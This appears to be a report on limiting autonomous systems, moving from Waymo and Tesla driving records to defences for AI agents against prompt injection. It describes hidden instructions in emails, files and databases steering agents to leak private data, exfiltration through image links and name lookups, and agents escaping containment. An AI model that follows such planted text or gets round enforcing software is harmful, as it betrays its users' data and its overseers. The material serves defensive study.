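A monitor can give an attacker a new target. Torens and colleagues point out that repeated false detections of people, or false detections at several landing sites at once, could prevent an air taxi from landing.

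### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo operates driverless taxis in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The cars drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and passengers cannot send them outside the service area.

Waymo's latest safety figures cover about 271 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

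| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Crashes involving Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | about 80 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 185 |

Waymo counts every crash its cars were involved in, whoever was at fault. It estimates crash rates for human drivers from police reports and the distances people drive in the areas where it operates. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that Waymo applies a 32% correction to the injury figure for human drivers because they do not report every minor crash. The benefit Waymo reports therefore depends partly on its own estimates of human crash rates. Clubic adds that Waymo has not yet driven far enough to measure fatal crashes separately.

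The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, independently compared driverless cars with human drivers in a study published in July 2026, which covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies with self-driving cars have to report minor contacts that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. The researchers therefore read the federal reports of 736 incidents and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

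TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, on this measure, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

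Understanding AI, an outside reviewer, examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and concluded that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably a mechanical failure, in which a wheel came off.

Critics of the comparisons object that the average human-driven car is older and has fewer sensors, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). A new car with automatic emergency braking might beat that average even with a human driver. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that combined figures can obscure unusual cases and minor incidents. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, accepts that the cars are safer on a limited scale but considers the federal reporting system inadequate for tracking a large expansion.

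Waymo's record is good evidence that a driverless car can be safer than human drivers within a limited domain. It does not show how much of the benefit comes from the limits, because Waymo's cars also have better sensors than most cars and no driver who could be drunk or tired. Waymo's attempt to add freeways comes closest to testing what happens when the domain grows.

### Freeways and temporary closures

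| Date | Change to Waymo's freeway service |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo begins freeway trips in California |
| May 2026 | It pauses freeway trips after cars enter construction zones |
| June 2026 | It recalls nearly 3,900 cars over the problem |
| July 2026 | It resumes freeway trips |
| 11 November 2026 | California bars its driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then stops freeway service nationwide |
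| 19 November 2026 | It files another recall, over driving in closed freeway lanes |

These dates come mainly from Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Before the June recall, Waymo cars had driven past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones. In the autumn, three cars entered a closed stretch of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) noted that these incidents happened after Waymo had tried to correct the problem and after an earlier restriction. Waymo's filing lists 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

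A car can determine from its position whether it is on a freeway, but a map made last month does not show tonight's lane closure. To stay out of closed lanes, the car has to recognise cones, signs and police vehicles through its sensors. If the software fails to recognise the closure, it also does not detect that the car has left its domain. The DMV's ban works better as a limit because it depends only on location. It also took effect immediately, while Waymo was still working on a software remedy for the closed lanes.

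The same difficulty arises on ordinary streets. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets, and it recalled more than 3,000 cars because of standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). That month, a Waymo car stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand, lost sight of the officer behind passing vehicles, drove on and hit another vehicle. The crash led to a separate recall in November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

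Some repairs have not clearly worked. In late 2025 Waymo issued a recall to update its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into the recall in November 2026 because most of the known incidents had happened after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

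These failures are compatible with the good crash figures. Waymo has described its benchmark as one for surface streets, so the figures are weak evidence of safety on freeways. A car can also endanger workers by driving through a construction zone without hitting anyone, and a crash count doesn't include such cases.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the speed of a car while a human driver supervises. Tesla's manual described the steering feature, Autosteer, as intended for controlled-access highways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The limit was therefore largely advice to the driver, who had to notice when the car had left the intended conditions and take over.

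NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. By June 2022, when it widened the investigation, it had analysed 106 crashes in detail. In about a quarter of them, the main factor appeared to be that drivers were using Autopilot in conditions where the manual warned of limitations, such as other types of road, or rain and snow. In about half, the driver had not responded adequately to the traffic.

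In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent alerts and extra checks when drivers used Autosteer away from highways, and it suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not restrict Autosteer to the roads Tesla intended it for.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It immediately opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, citing its own tests and crashes in updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

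These findings cannot be compared with Waymo's percentages, because NHTSA counted crashes without calculating a rate per mile, and ConsumerAffairs points out that driver assistance, which needs an attentive driver, is a different kind of technology. Waymo can enforce its service area in software, whereas a Tesla driver could ignore the limits in the manual. Autopilot also relied on a person as its fallback, and people find it hard to stay alert when a car does most of the driving. A location check could have kept Autosteer off city streets, but it would not have made drivers more attentive on highways.

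### The cost of a narrow domain

Limits on where a vehicle may drive reduce the number of people it can serve. Waymo added about 50 million miles to its safety data between April and June 2026. At that pace it would drive about 200 million miles a year. US drivers cover more than 3 trillion, roughly 15,000 times as many. Losing freeway access changes its cars' routes, which could lengthen trips and affect their cost, and makes it harder for Waymo to compete with Uber and Lyft.

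Companies therefore have strong reasons to widen the domain. Waymo returned to freeways about two months after pausing, and in August 2026 it expanded its service area in Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox are competing for the same market. Waymo expands in steps, from closed-course trials to phased tests on public roads, but the freeway incidents show that these steps can miss important conditions. The differences between Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin also suggest that a good record in one domain is weak evidence about the next.

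In aviation, certification slows changes to machine-learning models. In *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, Torens, Schirmer and Durak consider an aircraft with one model for detecting people at low altitudes and another for high altitudes. A single new model for both ranges would have to go through the most demanding parts of certification again, so they propose keeping the two existing models and switching between them.

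Their method also works for sensors. In one example, a laser altimeter is valid up to 30 metres above the ground and a satellite-based one from 15 to 1,000 metres. Both are valid between 15 and 30 metres, so the aircraft can switch from one to the other without losing a valid reading. The software switches on enough components to cover every state the aircraft could reach in the next step, if such components exist. If the satellite-based altimeter worked only above 40 metres, the aircraft would have no valid reading between 30 and 40, and the designers would have to add another sensor or forbid flight at those heights. A developer can widen a system's domain by combining components, without retraining its models, but each component still needs its own data, tests and limits.

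## What does limiting the permissions of an AI agent achieve?

The operator of the email assistant can limit what it is able to do after it reads messages from strangers. The operator cannot control what those messages say, whereas the operator of a driverless taxi can decide where it drives. In tests, limits enforced by ordinary code have often brought the attack success rate close to zero, though the protected agents usually finish fewer tasks. An attacker can still do harm within these limits, for instance by getting the assistant to give its user false information.

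### Whose privileges the assistant uses

David C's description of a language model as a confusable deputy refers to a problem the programmer Norm Hardy wrote about in 1988. The original confused deputy was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user told it to save output under the name of the billing file in that directory, and it overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the computer checked only the compiler's rights.

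The email assistant can fail in the same way, since it can open the user's mail and send messages in the user's name, while a stranger who writes to it can do neither. Hence David C's advice to limit it to the stranger's own privileges while it reads the message. A security model that Biba published in 1977 contains much the same rule, which Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, apply to agents. A program that reads data from a less trusted source drops to that source's level of trust, and from there it cannot authorise actions reserved for a higher level. In terms of permissions, an assistant that has read messages from n authors keeps only

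P(user) ∩ P(author 1) ∩ ... ∩ P(author n)

where P(x) is the set of things that x may do, and ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common.

If one of the authors is a stranger who may only send the user mail, the assistant can do little more than show the user an answer. It cannot file, forward or reply to anything until it starts a new session without that message. An assistant that loses its permissions whenever it opens the inbox is safe but not very useful. The developer can avoid this by splitting the work between two models, so that the one with the permissions never reads the stranger's text.

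Least privilege also applies before the assistant has read anything. The assistant does not need to send mail to summarise the inbox, so it should not be able to send any while it carries out that request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains why this is harder for agents than for phone apps. An Android app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can agree to them at installation. An agent's purpose depends on what the user types next, so its permissions have to change with each request, and something has to work out which ones are needed. Some systems use another language model for this, which gives attackers a new component to fool.

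### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, later proposed a simpler test. If an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, an attacker can instruct it to steal the data. Willison calls this combination a "lethal trifecta".

Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule in October 2025. Under its "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of three abilities within a session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

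The email assistant has all three properties. The messages in an inbox are both private data and untrusted text, so the easiest property to remove is the third, the ability to send messages. The assistant would then draft messages but not send them.

The rule is easy to apply, but an agent with only two of the properties can still do some kinds of harm. For example, an agent with no private data can follow an attacker's instructions to delete bookings or order goods. Counting properties within one session can also miss attacks that span several sessions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text.

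An agent may be able to send data out through a channel its developer overlooked. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked its user before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it ran "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable, without asking. Ping first looks up the other computer's name, and that lookup can carry data. A hidden instruction in a code file could therefore make the agent read secret keys and leak them through the lookup. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real products. Uncontrolled flows of information played a part in all of them, and excessive privileges played a part in at least six.

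Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, show why closing one route may achieve nothing. Their example is a developer who runs a booking platform and uses OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to handle customers' emails. A malicious customer hides an instruction in an attachment, telling the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out. The attack needs the agent to follow the instruction, and it needs an open route for the data. Van hamme and colleagues rate every way of achieving each of these. Because an attacker will use the easiest way, they take the highest rating for each, then the lower of the two results:

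likelihood = min (highest rating for injecting the instruction, highest rating for getting data out)

The risk score is this likelihood multiplied by the impact. If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the unprotected agent scores 3 × 3 = 9. The developer can run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access. This blocks one way to get data out, but the agent can still send data with its email tool, which runs outside the sandbox, or put it in the address of an image that the Telegram messaging app loads automatically. The highest rating for getting data out is still 3, so the score stays at 9. It falls to 3 only if the developer also restricts outgoing mail to approved recipients and removes suspicious links from the agent's messages.

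These ratings are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies. They also cover only the routes that the analysts thought of, so an overlooked route would make the real risk higher. Van hamme and colleagues also describe a case with no attacker, in which the agent corrupts booking records by issuing a faulty database command. Giving the agent read-only access to the database cuts the score for this case from 6 to 3.

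### An email request under CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is the best-known attempt to let an agent handle untrusted text and still act. It builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose the user of the email assistant writes, "Find Anna's latest email about the budget and send a summary to Ben."

A planning model receives this request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program, which in simplified form looks like this:

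```
message = find_email(sender="Anna", topic="budget")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this email", message)
send_email(recipient="Ben", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. For the first line, it retrieves Anna's email and stores it under the name "message" without showing it to the planning model. It also attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may read it. For the second line, it gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The summary inherits the email's labels.

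Before the third line takes effect, the interpreter runs a policy check. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy is a Python function that receives the proposed action, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for the email assistant might allow the message only if Ben is already entitled to read Anna's email. This approach is called information-flow control. The system labels data by origin and sensitivity, and checks the labels before the data can influence an action or leave the system.

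Suppose an attacker has taken over Anna's account and her email contains an instruction to forward the user's invoices to an outside address. The quarantined model may well try to follow the instruction, but it can only return text. The program has no step that opens the invoices. The planning model could have added one, but it never receives the instruction, so rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker.

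The labels matter when the user's request relies on information in an email. If the request is "Send the budget to the address Anna gives in her message", the program has to take the recipient from untrusted text, and the attacker can supply their own address. The program still runs as planned, so only the policy check can stop the message, because the address came from an email and the address's owner has no right to see the budget.

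### Attacks that CaMeL does not stop

Whoever controls Anna's account can still decide what the summary contains. Ben might read that the budget is approved, or that a supplier has a new bank account, and act on it. CaMeL's developers state explicitly that it does not aim to prevent such attacks, as Narisetty and colleagues note.

An attacker can also choose between steps that the plan already contains. Suppose the user asks the assistant to add Anna's message to the calendar if it is a meeting request. The program needs a branch for each case, and the message determines which branch runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. It does little harm in a calendar, but could do more if a branch makes a payment.

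A careless plan can give an attacker even more control. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL without its policy checks on a banking task that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to one of the agent's tools. Whoever wrote the file could therefore use all those tools, even though the planning model never read the file.

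The labels can also be wrong. Most systems trust whatever the user types, so an instruction that the user unknowingly pastes from a website counts as the user's own. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES, another system that tracks labels, treats unlabelled text as trusted.

Garby and colleagues found subtler errors in how CaMeL updates its labels. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false if a secret bank balance is below some threshold, and sends an email if "rich" is still true. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program changes it. When the balance is high, the variable stays unchanged and keeps its public label, so the email goes out and the recipient knows the balance is above the threshold.

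CaMeL also retries programs that fail, and whether the policy blocks each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact. Twenty such facts can identify a six-digit code, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. These leaks may be hard to exploit, because they need a program of a particular form and the planning model writes the first version before any outside text arrives.

### Design patterns with fewer moving parts

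Many agents do not need the full CaMeL design. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs based on one principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can reliably meet this standard, so each design gives up some flexibility.

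| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent cannot respond to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Hostile text can still change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can cause a wrong answer about itself |
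| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles stored values by name, and a model without tools reads them | The values themselves may be false |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without privileges, as in CaMeL | Hostile text can still change the content of a message |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The prompt still determines the first action |

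The map-reduce pattern suits a request to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. An agent that reads all the files together could follow an instruction in one of them and send out the others. The pattern instead has a separate model look at each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a hostile file sent to the accounts department, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

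Context minimisation protects against malicious instructions from the user. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give a large discount. The system first turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's words, so the model writes its reply from the search results alone.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three of the patterns suitable for an email and calendar assistant: plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute. If the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, any of these patterns can fix the recipient in advance, but none can guarantee that a hostile calendar entry will not change the text the boss receives.

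### How many tasks the agent can still do

In its developers' tests with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, who cite these figures, add that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter text, because the programs it writes are longer than ordinary tool calls.

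Garby and colleagues measured a much larger loss. They tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each three times without an attack, and compared it with Randori, their own agent, which they wrote in a programming language called LLMbda. They proved with proof-checking software that LLMbda tracks labels correctly, so it avoids the leak through the variable "rich". The table shows how many of the 48 runs each system completed.

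| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 | 18 |
| Randori, checks on | 36 | 31 |
| Randori, checks on and no exceptions | not tested | 26 |

Turning on the policy checks roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. With only 16 different tasks, each completion rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points, but another system, TypeGuard, showed a similar drop. It completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policy checks and 8 with them, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Some tasks require what a strict policy forbids, such as paying a bill whose details come from an untrusted file.

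Randori handles such tasks by letting its planning model approve particular uses of untrusted data in advance. These approvals led to its two failures in 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Without advance approval, Randori blocks this attack, but it also blocks legitimate payments of the same kind.

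In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that would never appear in the plan for the user's task. Writing the plan before reading untrusted text is generally enough to stop those attacks. The labels and policies matter mainly in the other 47 combinations, so the low failure rate does not mean that the labels stopped over a thousand attacks. Even with its policy checks off, CaMeL using MiMo-v2.5 resisted 138 of 141 attacks from those 47 combinations.

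*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the model read untrusted text and propose an action, then checks the action immediately before it takes effect. The system works out the permissions from the user's authenticated request, so nothing the model writes can widen them. For a proposed email, it checks details such as the recipient against these permissions. It also records where data came from, to see whether private or untrusted data could have influenced a dangerous action.

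On AgentDojo, PACE reduced the success rate of the most effective type of attack from 48% to 0% with a Qwen model, from 99.8% to 5.1% with a DeepSeek model, and from 100% to 8.1% with a GPT model. Across the full versions of the eight benchmarks, it lowered the agents' normal performance by at most three percentage points. This is a far smaller drop than CaMeL's, presumably because an agent using PACE can change its plan as it learns more.

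However, in a smaller comparison on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, PACE cut the completion rate from 66.7% to 33.3%. Li and colleagues' strongest guarantees also apply only to a stricter version than the one they tested. The tested version could restore an action that one check had blocked if another check approved it.

In the same study, CaMeL completed 0%, 3.75% and 0% of the AgentDyn tasks with three different models, while undefended agents completed between 63% and 75%. CaMeL commits to a plan before it sees any data, so it is poorly suited to tasks whose later steps depend on what it finds.

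The security figures for CaMeL are harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues measured attack success rates of up to 36% against it on AgentDojo, whereas *AutoDojo* (2026) reports low rates across several models, and Garby and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on the banking tasks with policy checks on. Differences in how each team set up CaMeL may explain the varying results, so a single published rate is weak evidence of how secure a particular installation is.

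### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, with one coordinating the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not necessarily protect the whole group. In their test, a coordinating agent had one agent to query a database and another to send messages. They asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the details to an outside address.

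The database agent returned the text to the coordinator, which correctly treated it as untrusted. The coordinator then sent the messaging agent an instruction to send the summary to Julie, with the summary included in the same message. The messaging agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its planning model read the hidden instruction along with the rest and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

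As a remedy, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which gives agents two channels. The coordinator's instruction contains only trusted text, such as "send the provided content to the recipient". The summary travels separately as a labelled value, and the messaging agent's planning model never reads it. This works much like the placeholders in a parameterised database query.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models.

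| Protection | Average attack success | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 36.1% | 24.6% |
| CaMeL for each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All of these tests ran without policy checks, so they measure how well separate planning protects the choice of actions and don't reflect the drawback that Garby and colleagues found when they switched the checks on. The tests also used a fixed set of attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove it would resist stronger ones.

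Most of the protected agents' failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before it could know which steps the data would require. In some less obvious failures, an agent that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for a nearby machine or period instead. The agent above it was already following a fixed program, so it continued with the wrong data. A person who receives the final report may not notice the error either.

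### Attackers who know the rules

Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks, and most of the evidence for limits on permissions also comes from fixed attacks. But when permissions are limited, an adaptive attacker who fools the model must still achieve their goal through actions that the policy permits, or find a mistake in the policy or in the code that enforces it.

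Narisetty and colleagues tried the second approach against Progent, a system that checks every tool call against rules about which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. A language model writes these rules from the user's request and can loosen them after reading the results of earlier calls. The attack targeted that model by presenting the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The averages cover three groups of AgentDojo tasks.

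| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its milder wording may have made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the low figure could reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. In one of the three groups, no attack worked even on the undefended agent. The paper comes from LaunchSafe, a company that builds this kind of defence, and has not been peer-reviewed. Its clearest finding is that, with Progent, the agent completed about 40% fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

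Li and colleagues ran an automated search for attacks that would test PACE, with up to 50 attempts at each of 30 goals that the user's request did not authorise. The search reached 21 of the goals on an undefended agent and none with PACE, though with so few cases the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%. They also tested Progent on PASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, where between 62.5% and 80% of attacks succeeded, compared with 85% to 97.5% without a defence. Evidently, a set of rules that works well for one collection of tasks and attacks can fail to stop most of the attacks in another.

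None of these tests settles how well such limits hold against a skilled attacker. Nobody has yet tested CaMeL, Progent and similar systems with the kind of large, independent attack that Nasr and colleagues organised, and Narisetty and colleagues identify this as the main gap in the evidence. It also remains unclear whether an attacker could succeed using only actions that the rules allow.

### Asking a person

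When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the usual solution is to ask the user. The Rule of Two relies on user approval for agents with all three dangerous properties, and CaMeL can prompt the user to approve an action that depends on untrusted data. Approval suits rare and serious actions, such as a first payment to a new account, because the user may have information that the system lacks.

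Asking the user for approval works less well as a routine. An assistant that asks about 50 times a day makes about 12,500 requests in 250 working days. If one of them comes from an attacker, the user has probably approved thousands of harmless ones before it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and approval requests also use up much of the time automation was supposed to save.

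Even an attentive user may lack the information to decide whether to approve a request. "Send email to Ben?" looks harmless if the request does not show that the message contains the user's tax return. An attacker can also deceive the user directly. Many people will let the assistant add a fake meeting invitation to their calendar if it is convincing. Human weaknesses contributed to two of the eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

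Data labels could make approval requests rarer and more useful. If the recipient's address came from the user's own contacts and the recipient may already read the content, the assistant doesn't need to ask. If the address came from a stranger's email, the request can include that fact. A developer can also require approval only for actions the user cannot reverse, and let the assistant create drafts or move messages between folders without asking.

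### Limits in products that people use

Products on the market tend to use simpler limits than CaMeL. Claude Code asks for approval before many commands, and OpenClaw can run an agent's commands in a sandbox without network access, though the default setup that Van hamme and colleagues assessed had no sandbox. An operator could add stricter rules to an existing agent with a system such as Progent, which can sit between the agent and its tools without changes to the agent's code.

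Programming agents are especially hard to restrict because they often work through a command line. An agent allowed to run any command can read files, install software and contact other computers, so a list of approved tools achieves little if it includes the command line. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in an agent of this kind on 40 tasks, with instructions hidden in places such as files, file names and command output. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded.

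They then repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which give the model more structured tools. Only 102 (22%) worked again. The software around the model probably explains part of this drop, but some attacks would have failed on a second attempt anyway, and the products differ in more than their permissions. The experiment therefore does not show how much the permissions contributed.

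A sandbox or policy check also protects a system only if the agent cannot get around the software that enforces it. In 2026, laboratories' test agents reached outside systems despite limits meant to contain them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes OpenAI's case and recommends keeping the enforcing software small and designing it to withstand deliberate misuse by the agent, as an operating system must withstand a hostile program.

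## How much risk remains, and when is it acceptable?

Residual risk is what remains once all chosen defences and limits are in place. An attacker can still mislead an agent into harmful actions that its permissions allow, and the software that enforces the limits may have faults. The risk depends on how often attackers try, whether the defences fail against the same attacks, and how much harm one success can do. No general threshold determines when it is acceptable, so the operator has to weigh it against the system's benefits and the alternatives.

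### Repeated attempts

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts and a 99% chance in 460. An operator can also work backward from the risk they are willing to take. Suppose the email assistant receives 1,000 hostile messages a year, and its operator wants at most a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. Each message can then have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. It is hard to establish such a low rate by testing. If n independent test attacks all fail, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n, so confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attacks, all failing. Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5 had 8,000 attempts, 200 in each of 40 scenarios. The test attacks would also have to resemble those that real attackers will use.

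Treating the attempts as independent can overstate the danger to a single target. Suppose one assistant in 100 always obeys a certain hostile message and the others never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but sending the message 100 times to one randomly chosen assistant works only 1% of the time. The attacker does much better by sending it once to each of 100 assistants. Opus 5's failures in Anthropic's computer-use test were similarly concentrated, all in one of 14 scenarios. Treating attempts as independent can also understate the danger, because attackers who learn from their failures become more likely to succeed.

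Limiting the harm from each attack helps even when the attack success rate is uncertain. Suppose a payment assistant receives 1,000 false invoices a year, each for $20,000, and pays 1% of them. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $200,000. A better model that pays only 0.1% of them reduces this to $20,000. If the operator keeps the old model but caps each payment to a new account at $200, the expected loss is $2,000. If an attacker then finds a wording that always works, the operator loses $20 million with the better model, but $200,000 with the old model and the cap.

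Some failures do most of their harm the first time they happen. If an assistant leaks a patient's diagnosis once, most of the damage to that patient is done, so the operator has to limit which records the assistant can open. The operator can also try to stop an attack before it succeeds. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early sign of one.

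### When layers miss the same attacks

Defence in depth means using several protections so that a system stays safe if some fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) justifies it on the grounds that no single safety technique is reliable enough. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

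Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, both miss 10%, and the second filter adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For two filters that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, or 5.5% when ρ is 0.5.

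In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this correlation for software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. One layer was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the layers should have blocked.

| Layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
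|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges gave only about as much protection as 1.3 independent layers, since 0.105 raised to the power 1.3 is roughly 0.052. The rules and the judge gave about as much as two. The judges may have failed together because they work in similar ways, or because some harmful actions are hard for anyone to recognise. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the correlation to this difficulty, depending on the calculation method.

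A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other layers. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate, which counts actions referred to a person as missed, from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. With referrals still counted as missed, adding the original rules caught 86 missed cases across the four possible groups of three judges, while adding the fourth judge caught 22. If referrals count as caught, the numbers are 31 and 21. The advantage of the rules therefore depends partly on whether someone reviews the referred actions and decides correctly.

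Correlated errors also occur in ordinary software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar pattern in programs written by language models. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the errors had been independent.

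Adding more layers of the same kind may therefore stop helping. Suppose every filter misses the same 5% of attacks, and each independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. One filter then misses 10% of attacks, two together miss about 5.3%, and a hundred would still miss 5%. An attacker who discovers which attacks every filter misses can use only those and get through every time.

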